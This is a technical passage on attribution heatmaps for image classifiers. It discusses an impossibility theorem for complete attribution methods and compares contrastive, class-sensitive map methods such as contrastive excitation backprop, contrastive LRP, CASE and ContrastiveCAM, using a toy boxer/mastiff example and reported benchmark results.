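Let the pixel be 1 in the picture and 0 in the baseline, and suppose that $f(1) = f(0) = 0$. The map then assigns the pixel a value of zero. But near 1, the score could be flat, rise steeply or fall steeply. The map would be the same in all three cases, even though brightening the pixel would affect the score differently in each.

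The main theorem generalises this example. Someone sees only the map and has to decide between two descriptions of how the score behaves near the picture. For any rule of decision, the worst-case chances of a correct answer satisfy

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

Specificity is the chance of being right when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the chance of being right when the second is true. Flipping a coin also gives specificity and sensitivity that add up to 1.

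The theorem assumes that the baseline extends beyond the range of pixel values in question, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which Bilodeau and colleagues consider typical of neural networks. The result concerns the worst case over all such networks, so it doesn't mean that every integrated gradients map is useless. The theorem still applies after subtracting a rival class's logit, because the difference between two logits is also a function of the picture.

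The plain gradient isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always shows whether a sufficiently small change to a pixel affects the score. But when they changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, all the methods, including the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, performed close to chance. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments don't measure how well the methods predict the effect of hiding a whole region, which is what people usually take a heatmap to show.

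*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, arguing that a linear model can't describe a highly nonlinear one. But "linear" here refers to a property of the attribution method, and the networks in the proof are simple outside the region of interest. The paper separately shows that scores for individual features fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, which suits photographs because neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information.

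*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also describes a problem caused by correlation, and includes a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. If two features contain nearly the same information, equally accurate networks may rely on different ones. No single ranking of the two features can then match every network. This matters for claims about a task in general, but a map explaining one particular network needs to be right about that network, even if a retrained one would need a different map.

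The properties themselves are also open to question. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the usual axioms lead to methods with similar results, so agreement among these methods is weak evidence that they are right. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every additive method depends on choices such as the baseline, and that a heatmap should come with a statement of these choices.

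Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on inputs altered to test it. They calculate that, for ten pixels and a score that can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change matters, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method can't replace a full map, but it is practical for a few regions that a map has already marked. To check whether the muzzle explains "boxer" rather than "mastiff", one can cover it in several ways, cover other regions of the same size for comparison, and record both logits each time.

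## Ways to make a map depend on the class

When a method returns nearly the same map for two classes, the maps may still differ slightly. Most fixes try to bring out that difference by subtracting what the maps share. Others temporarily alter the network, change the backward pass at every layer, or train the network with a different loss.

A small network with three classes helps to compare them. It has four features: a dog's body ($d$), a boxer's muzzle ($b$), a mastiff's wrinkles ($m$) and a cat's ears ($e$).

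$$S_{\text{boxer}} = 2d + 2b, \qquad S_{\text{mastiff}} = 2d + 2m, \qquad S_{\text{cat}} = 2e$$

### Negating the final layer's weights

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced excitation backpropagation together with a contrastive version, which works as follows:

1. Compute the shares that the target class passes to the layer below through its positive weights.
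2. Construct a "not this class" unit, whose weights are the target's with their signs reversed, and compute its shares.
3. Subtract these shares from the target's and send the result down by the ordinary rule.
4. Set negative values in the finished map to zero.

In the notation used earlier for the z-plus rule, the map before the last step is

$$R^c = Z_1^+ \cdots Z_{L-1}^+\,(Z_L^+ - N_L^+)\,e_c$$

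where $N_L^+$ contains the shares computed from the negated weights. Suppose three equally active units have the weights 3, 1 and −2 for the target. The target's shares are $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$, those of the negated unit are $(0, 0, 1)$, and the difference is $(0.75, 0.25, -1)$. No unit has a share in both, so nothing cancels at the final layer. Cancellation starts further down, where supporting and opposing units draw on the same features.

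No other class appears in this formula. A unit that responds to a dog's body and supports both breeds keeps its positive share in both maps. The method therefore contrasts evidence for and against a single class rather than contrasting two classes.

Zhang and colleagues tested it with the pointing game. The table gives the percentage of hits on the difficult photographs.

| Network | PASCAL VOC, plain | PASCAL VOC, contrastive | COCO, plain | COCO, contrastive |
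|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-S | 52.9 | 61.7 | 27.7 | 37.0 |
| VGG16 | 55.1 | 66.8 | 32.5 | 44.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 60.4 | 72.3 | 37.1 | 48.3 |

They also applied the subtraction to other methods. On GoogLeNet and the difficult VOC photographs, it raised DeconvNet's score from 49.4% to 67.7%. CAM's score stayed at 61.9% because its map for the negated class is the negative of the original, so subtracting it only doubles the values. Gradient magnitudes ignore signs, so the subtraction produced a blank map. The subtraction thus helps methods that discard negative signals by restoring some of the evidence against the class.

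The contrastive map usually covers only the most distinctive part of an object. When Zhang and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around dominant objects in ImageNet photographs, the error was 57.0% with contrast and 38.7% without it.

### Subtracting the map of all other classes

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied a similar idea to LRP. Contrastive LRP computes the target's relevance map $R^c$ and a second map $R^{\text{rest}}$ for the opposite concept, such as "non-zebra" for "zebra":

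$$R^c_{\text{contrastive}} = \max(0,\; R^c - R^{\text{rest}})$$

For the second map, one can use the target's negated weights, as Zhang and colleagues did, or divide the target's score equally among the other classes. With 1,000 classes, each other class then starts with $S_c/999$. Both maps distribute the same total score, so they need no rescaling before the subtraction.

Gu and colleagues found that in photographs of zebras and elephants, LRP marked both animals whichever one they requested, while contrastive LRP marked only the requested one. To test faithfulness, they covered a 9 × 9 patch around the highest point of each map and measured how far the true class's activation fell. On VGG16, it fell by 0.371 with LRP, 0.384 and 0.391 with the two contrastive versions, and 0.448 with guided backpropagation, even though guided backpropagation's maps hardly depend on the class. On AlexNet,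 it fell further with both contrastive versions than with guided backpropagation.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the maps for similar classes remain similar. This is partly because the method gives every other class the same weight. "Mastiff" supplies only 1/999 of what the method subtracts from the "boxer" map, so features shared only by dogs mostly remain in the map.

*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) raises another objection to equal penalties. In its small example, the penalties from two other classes reduce the relevance of a useful hidden unit to zero, and the map then marks the wrong input.

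### Removing the direction shared with confused classes

*CASE* chooses its comparison classes from the network's own mistakes. It works at the last convolutional layer:

1. Find the classes that the network most often confuses with the target on a validation set. Three are usually enough.
2. Compute the gradient $\gamma_c$ of the target's logit and the average gradient $\bar\gamma$ of the confused classes' logits.
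3. Remove from $\gamma_c$ the part that points in the direction of $\bar\gamma$.
4. Multiply the result by the activations, add up the channels, set negative values to zero and enlarge the map.

The third step is an orthogonal projection:

$$\gamma_c^{\perp} = \gamma_c - \frac{\langle \gamma_c, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

In the four-feature network, the gradient for "boxer" is $(2, 2, 0, 0)$ and the gradient for "mastiff" is $(2, 0, 2, 0)$. The fraction is $4/8 = 0.5$, so the corrected gradient is $(1, 2, -1, 0)$. The projection halves the weight of the dog's body, whereas the difference between the two logits would remove it. The remaining weight depends on the size of the shared term, even though that term doesn't affect the choice between the two breeds.

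CASE was the only method in its own comparison to pass the test on the two most likely classes every time. Its faithfulness results are weaker. The table shows the average drop in confidence after masking the top 5% of pixels.

| Network | CASE | Grad-CAM | $p$-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.205 | 0.192 | 0.35 |
| DenseNet | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.54 |
| ResNet | 0.141 | 0.136 | 0.37 |
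| VGG | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.84 |

CASE had no significant advantage over Grad-CAM on any network. On VGG, LayerCAM (a drop of 0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) did significantly better than CASE. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ as better, but its reported drop of 0.102 is significantly smaller than CASE's.

If the target's gradient points almost exactly in the shared direction, hardly anything remains after the projection, and the map may show mostly noise. Williamson and his co-authors checked 4,774 maps and found none in which the remainder was less than a ten-thousandth of the original gradient. That rules out only the most extreme cases, since a map that kept a thousandth of its gradient would have passed.

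### Mapping the difference and training with it

ContrastiveCAM, from *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, subtracts the HiResCAM map of one class from that of another:

$$C_{(c,d)} = M_c - M_d$$

In a network that ends with average pooling and a linear classifier without bias terms, the values of a HiResCAM map add up to the logit. The values of $C_{(c,d)}$ therefore add up to $S_c - S_d$, and the maps against all the other classes determine the probability exactly:

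$$P_c = \Big(\sum_d e^{-\sum_{ij} C_{(c,d),ij}}\Big)^{-1}$$

A grid cell that is zero in all the difference maps for a class doesn't contribute to that class's probability. This holds for cells of the last layer, each of which combines information from a large area of the photograph.

Setpal and Liu also use the differences to train networks that rely less on the background. For a picture with true class $y$, their loss is

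$$\ell = \log \sum_d \exp\Big(-\sum_{\text{object}} C_{(y,d),ij} + \sum_{\text{background}} \big|C_{(y,d),ij}\big|\Big)$$

Replacing the absolute values with $-C_{(y,d),ij}$ would give ordinary cross-entropy. With the absolute values, background evidence raises the loss even when it favours the correct class. The table compares ResNet-50 networks trained with each loss. In the Waterbirds training images, water birds appear on water and land birds on land, and the test images swap these backgrounds.

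| Dataset and loss | Share of the map on the background | Accuracy, usual backgrounds | Accuracy, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, cross-entropy | 46.1% | 98.7% | 41.7% |
| Waterbirds, new loss | 12.9% | 94.4% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet, cross-entropy | 31.8% | 82.9% | 74.8% |
| ImageNet, new loss | 14.9% | 81.9% | 75.8% |

The smaller share on the background is weak evidence, because the loss penalises that quantity directly. The accuracy on changed backgrounds is better evidence, since it doesn't involve the maps. It suggests the maps had located background evidence the network used. However, part of the gain comes from the object masks that training requires. On Waterbirds, another method that used the same masks without ContrastiveCAM reached 72.7%.

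### Taking a training step first

Meta-saliency, which Rebuffi and colleagues propose, can be combined with any backpropagation method. It takes one training step that makes the target class more likely for the photograph, then computes the map with the new weights:

$$\theta'_c = \theta - 2\varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell_c(\theta, x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is the photograph, and $\ell_c$ is the loss if $c$ were the correct label. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes moved closer to zero for nearly all the methods tested. The procedure adds one forward and one backward pass.

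This improvement is hard to interpret because the two maps no longer explain the same network. If the network is confident in the top class, the loss for that class is close to zero and the step barely changes the weights. The loss for the least likely class is large, so the step changes the weights much more. Rebuffi and colleagues expected the step to destroy the information in the map for the absent class, and the map in their example looks more random. But making that map more random lowers the correlation without improving the map for a class that is present.

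They also found that meta-saliency maps persist longer when one randomizes the network from the top down, which they attribute to greater class sensitivity. A less favourable explanation is that the training step puts some class information back into the randomized layers. They report no pixel-removal test of these maps.

### Correcting for conspicuous objects at every layer

Gur, Ali and Wolf (2020), in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, blame the problem on "saliency bias". Strong activations draw a map towards a conspicuous object even when the user has asked about another one. Their method starts by replacing the logits with scores that depend on how close each class's logit is to the target's:

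$$\hat y = \text{softmax}\bigg(S_t \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tfrac{S_d - S_t}{\max_k |S_k - S_t|}\Big)^2\Big)\bigg)$$

The formula gives the target $t$ the highest score if $S_t$ is positive, even if the network predicted another class, and the lowest score if $S_t$ is negative. The least likely class is therefore a poor choice for testing this method.

Each convolutional layer then goes through four steps:

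1. Distribute the relevance from above in proportion to the absolute activations and weights, which gives a map $C$.
2. Use the sign of $C$ to divide the positions into foreground and background. Measure how closely each position's activations match the average foreground, compared with the average background ($F_x$). Do the same for the gradients ($F_g$).
3. Add a correction, in which $A$ is the relevance distributed by the weights alone and $M$ is activation times gradient:

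$$r = A + F_g + \frac{F_x + M}{1 + e^{-C}}$$

4. Subtract a constant from the nonzero positions so that the total relevance stays the same.

$F_x$ and $M$ depend on the activations, so they respond to any conspicuous object. The fraction reduces them more where $C$ is low, keeping 88% of their value at $C = 2$ but only 12% at $C = -2$.

Gur and colleagues show the separation of classes only in sample images, but one of their removal tests gives indirect evidence. They removed pixels in order from least to most important and measured the area under the accuracy curve, first using maps for the predicted class and then maps for the true class. They consider RAP, another relevance method, insensitive to the class.

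| Method | Predicted class | True class | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 26.8 | 26.8 | 0 |
| Contrastive LRP | 29.8 | 31.6 | 1.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.8 | 39.4 | 1.6 |
| RAP | 38.7 | 38.7 | 0 |
| Attribution-guided factorization | 38.9 | 40.0 | 1.1 |

The two columns can differ only on misclassified pictures, and only if the map changes with the class. By this measure, attribution-guided factorization gained less from using the correct class than Grad-CAM or contrastive LRP did. Its score for the predicted class was only 0.2 points above RAP's. Omitting the factor that reduces saliency bias lowered its score from 38.9 to 37.5.

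Gur and colleagues say that their method shows which pixels belong to a class, and they distinguish this from showing which pixels affect the classification most. Someone who wants to know why the network made a decision needs the latter.

### Does subtraction create the difference?

Subtraction makes two maps differ by construction. As with max contrast, the ContrastiveCAM map for "boxer" against "mastiff" is always the exact negative of the map for "mastiff" against "boxer". CASE has a similar property. Suppose each of two classes is the other's only comparison class, and let $u$ and $v$ be their gradients, scaled to length 1, with cosine similarity $s$. The corrected gradients are $u - sv$ and $v - su$, and their similarity is

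$$\frac{(u - sv)\cdot(v - su)}{1 - s^2} = \frac{-s(1 - s^2)}{1 - s^2} = -s$$

The projection therefore turns two gradients with a similarity of 0.98 into gradients with a similarity of −0.98, and gradients that were more alike become more opposed. This relation is less exact when the projection uses the average of three comparison classes, and the finished maps also depend on the activations, but the projection still makes the maps for similar classes less alike.

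Passing a class-sensitivity test is weak evidence for a contrastive method. Suppose a method returns the same edge drawing for every class, plus faint random noise. Subtracting one map from another removes the drawing and leaves the noise, which display software then brightens. The resulting contrastive maps pass the test but contain no evidence for the classifier's decision. The pointing game is harder to pass this way, because noise would not land on the requested object more often than chance. The gains of contrastive excitation backpropagation in the pointing game are therefore more convincing than the low correlation between its maps for different classes.

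Sixt and colleagues accept that contrast increases class sensitivity, but object that it does not solve the underlying problem of the relevance rules. Below the final layer, the signal still passes through the same non-negative matrices, whose product approaches rank 1. Subtracting before or after those layers leaves the same small remainder and does not recover the information erased by averaging. Sixt and colleagues expect that additional fully connected layers would make the contrastive maps insensitive again.

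The pointing results show that enough of the difference between classes can remain to locate an object. They provide little evidence about fine detail within the object, which may be the same for every class. CASE and ContrastiveCAM avoid this problem because they stop at the last convolutional layer and keep negative gradients.

Defenders of contrastive maps can reply that users usually want to know why the classifier chose one class and not another. Eriksson and colleagues say contrastive maps aim to come closer to how people approach a classification task. A good answer to "why a boxer and not a mastiff?" has to be the reverse of the answer to "why a mastiff and not a boxer?", so opposite maps are correct in this case.

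The reply justifies the form of the maps, but it doesn't show that they mark the right regions. Testing that requires altering the marked regions and checking whether the balance between the two classes shifts as predicted. The weighted contrast passed such a test when Eriksson and colleagues blurred parts of bird photographs. Filling those parts with black or the average colour gave almost the same results, so the effect doesn't depend on blurring in particular. CASE's removal test recorded only the fall in the predicted class's confidence, so we can't tell from it whether the runner-up gained.

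### Choosing the comparison class

Changing the comparison class can change a map as much as changing the target class does. The table gives the weights of the four features for "boxer" under different comparisons. A map would show these weights multiplied by the activations.

| Comparison | Dog's body | Boxer's muzzle | Mastiff's wrinkles | Cat's ears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (logit) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
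| Mastiff | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Cat | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Average of mastiff and cat | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| CASE, with mastiff as the confused class | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

All five rows describe the same network.

An explanation of a single decision should compare the chosen class with another label the network could plausibly have given that photograph. CASE uses the same list of confused classes for every picture of a given class, so it can miss the relevant one. If a network nearly labelled a boxer "tennis ball" because of a toy in the dog's mouth, a comparison with other breeds won't mark the toy as evidence against "boxer". The list is more useful for studying what generally separates a class from those it is confused with. Negated weights don't involve a second class, so they suit a different task, finding the requested object among several.

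Subtracting the average over all other classes is rarely a good choice for signed maps, since it hardly changed the maps in the bird experiments.

A class-sensitivity test of a contrastive method should keep the comparison class fixed and change only the target. "Boxer against cat" and "mastiff against cat" give $(2, 2, 0, -2)$ and $(2, 0, 2, -2)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.67. The subtraction no longer forces these two maps to differ, so a difference between them is more informative about the method. Noise could still produce a difference, so the stability check is necessary here too.

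Users should choose the comparison class before they see any maps, since otherwise they can keep trying classes until a map confirms what they expected. If several rivals are plausible, computing a map against each is better. In the example, the muzzle supports "boxer" over both rivals, but the body supports it only over "cat". The body therefore helps explain why the network chose a dog breed over "cat", and the muzzle helps explain why it chose this breed.
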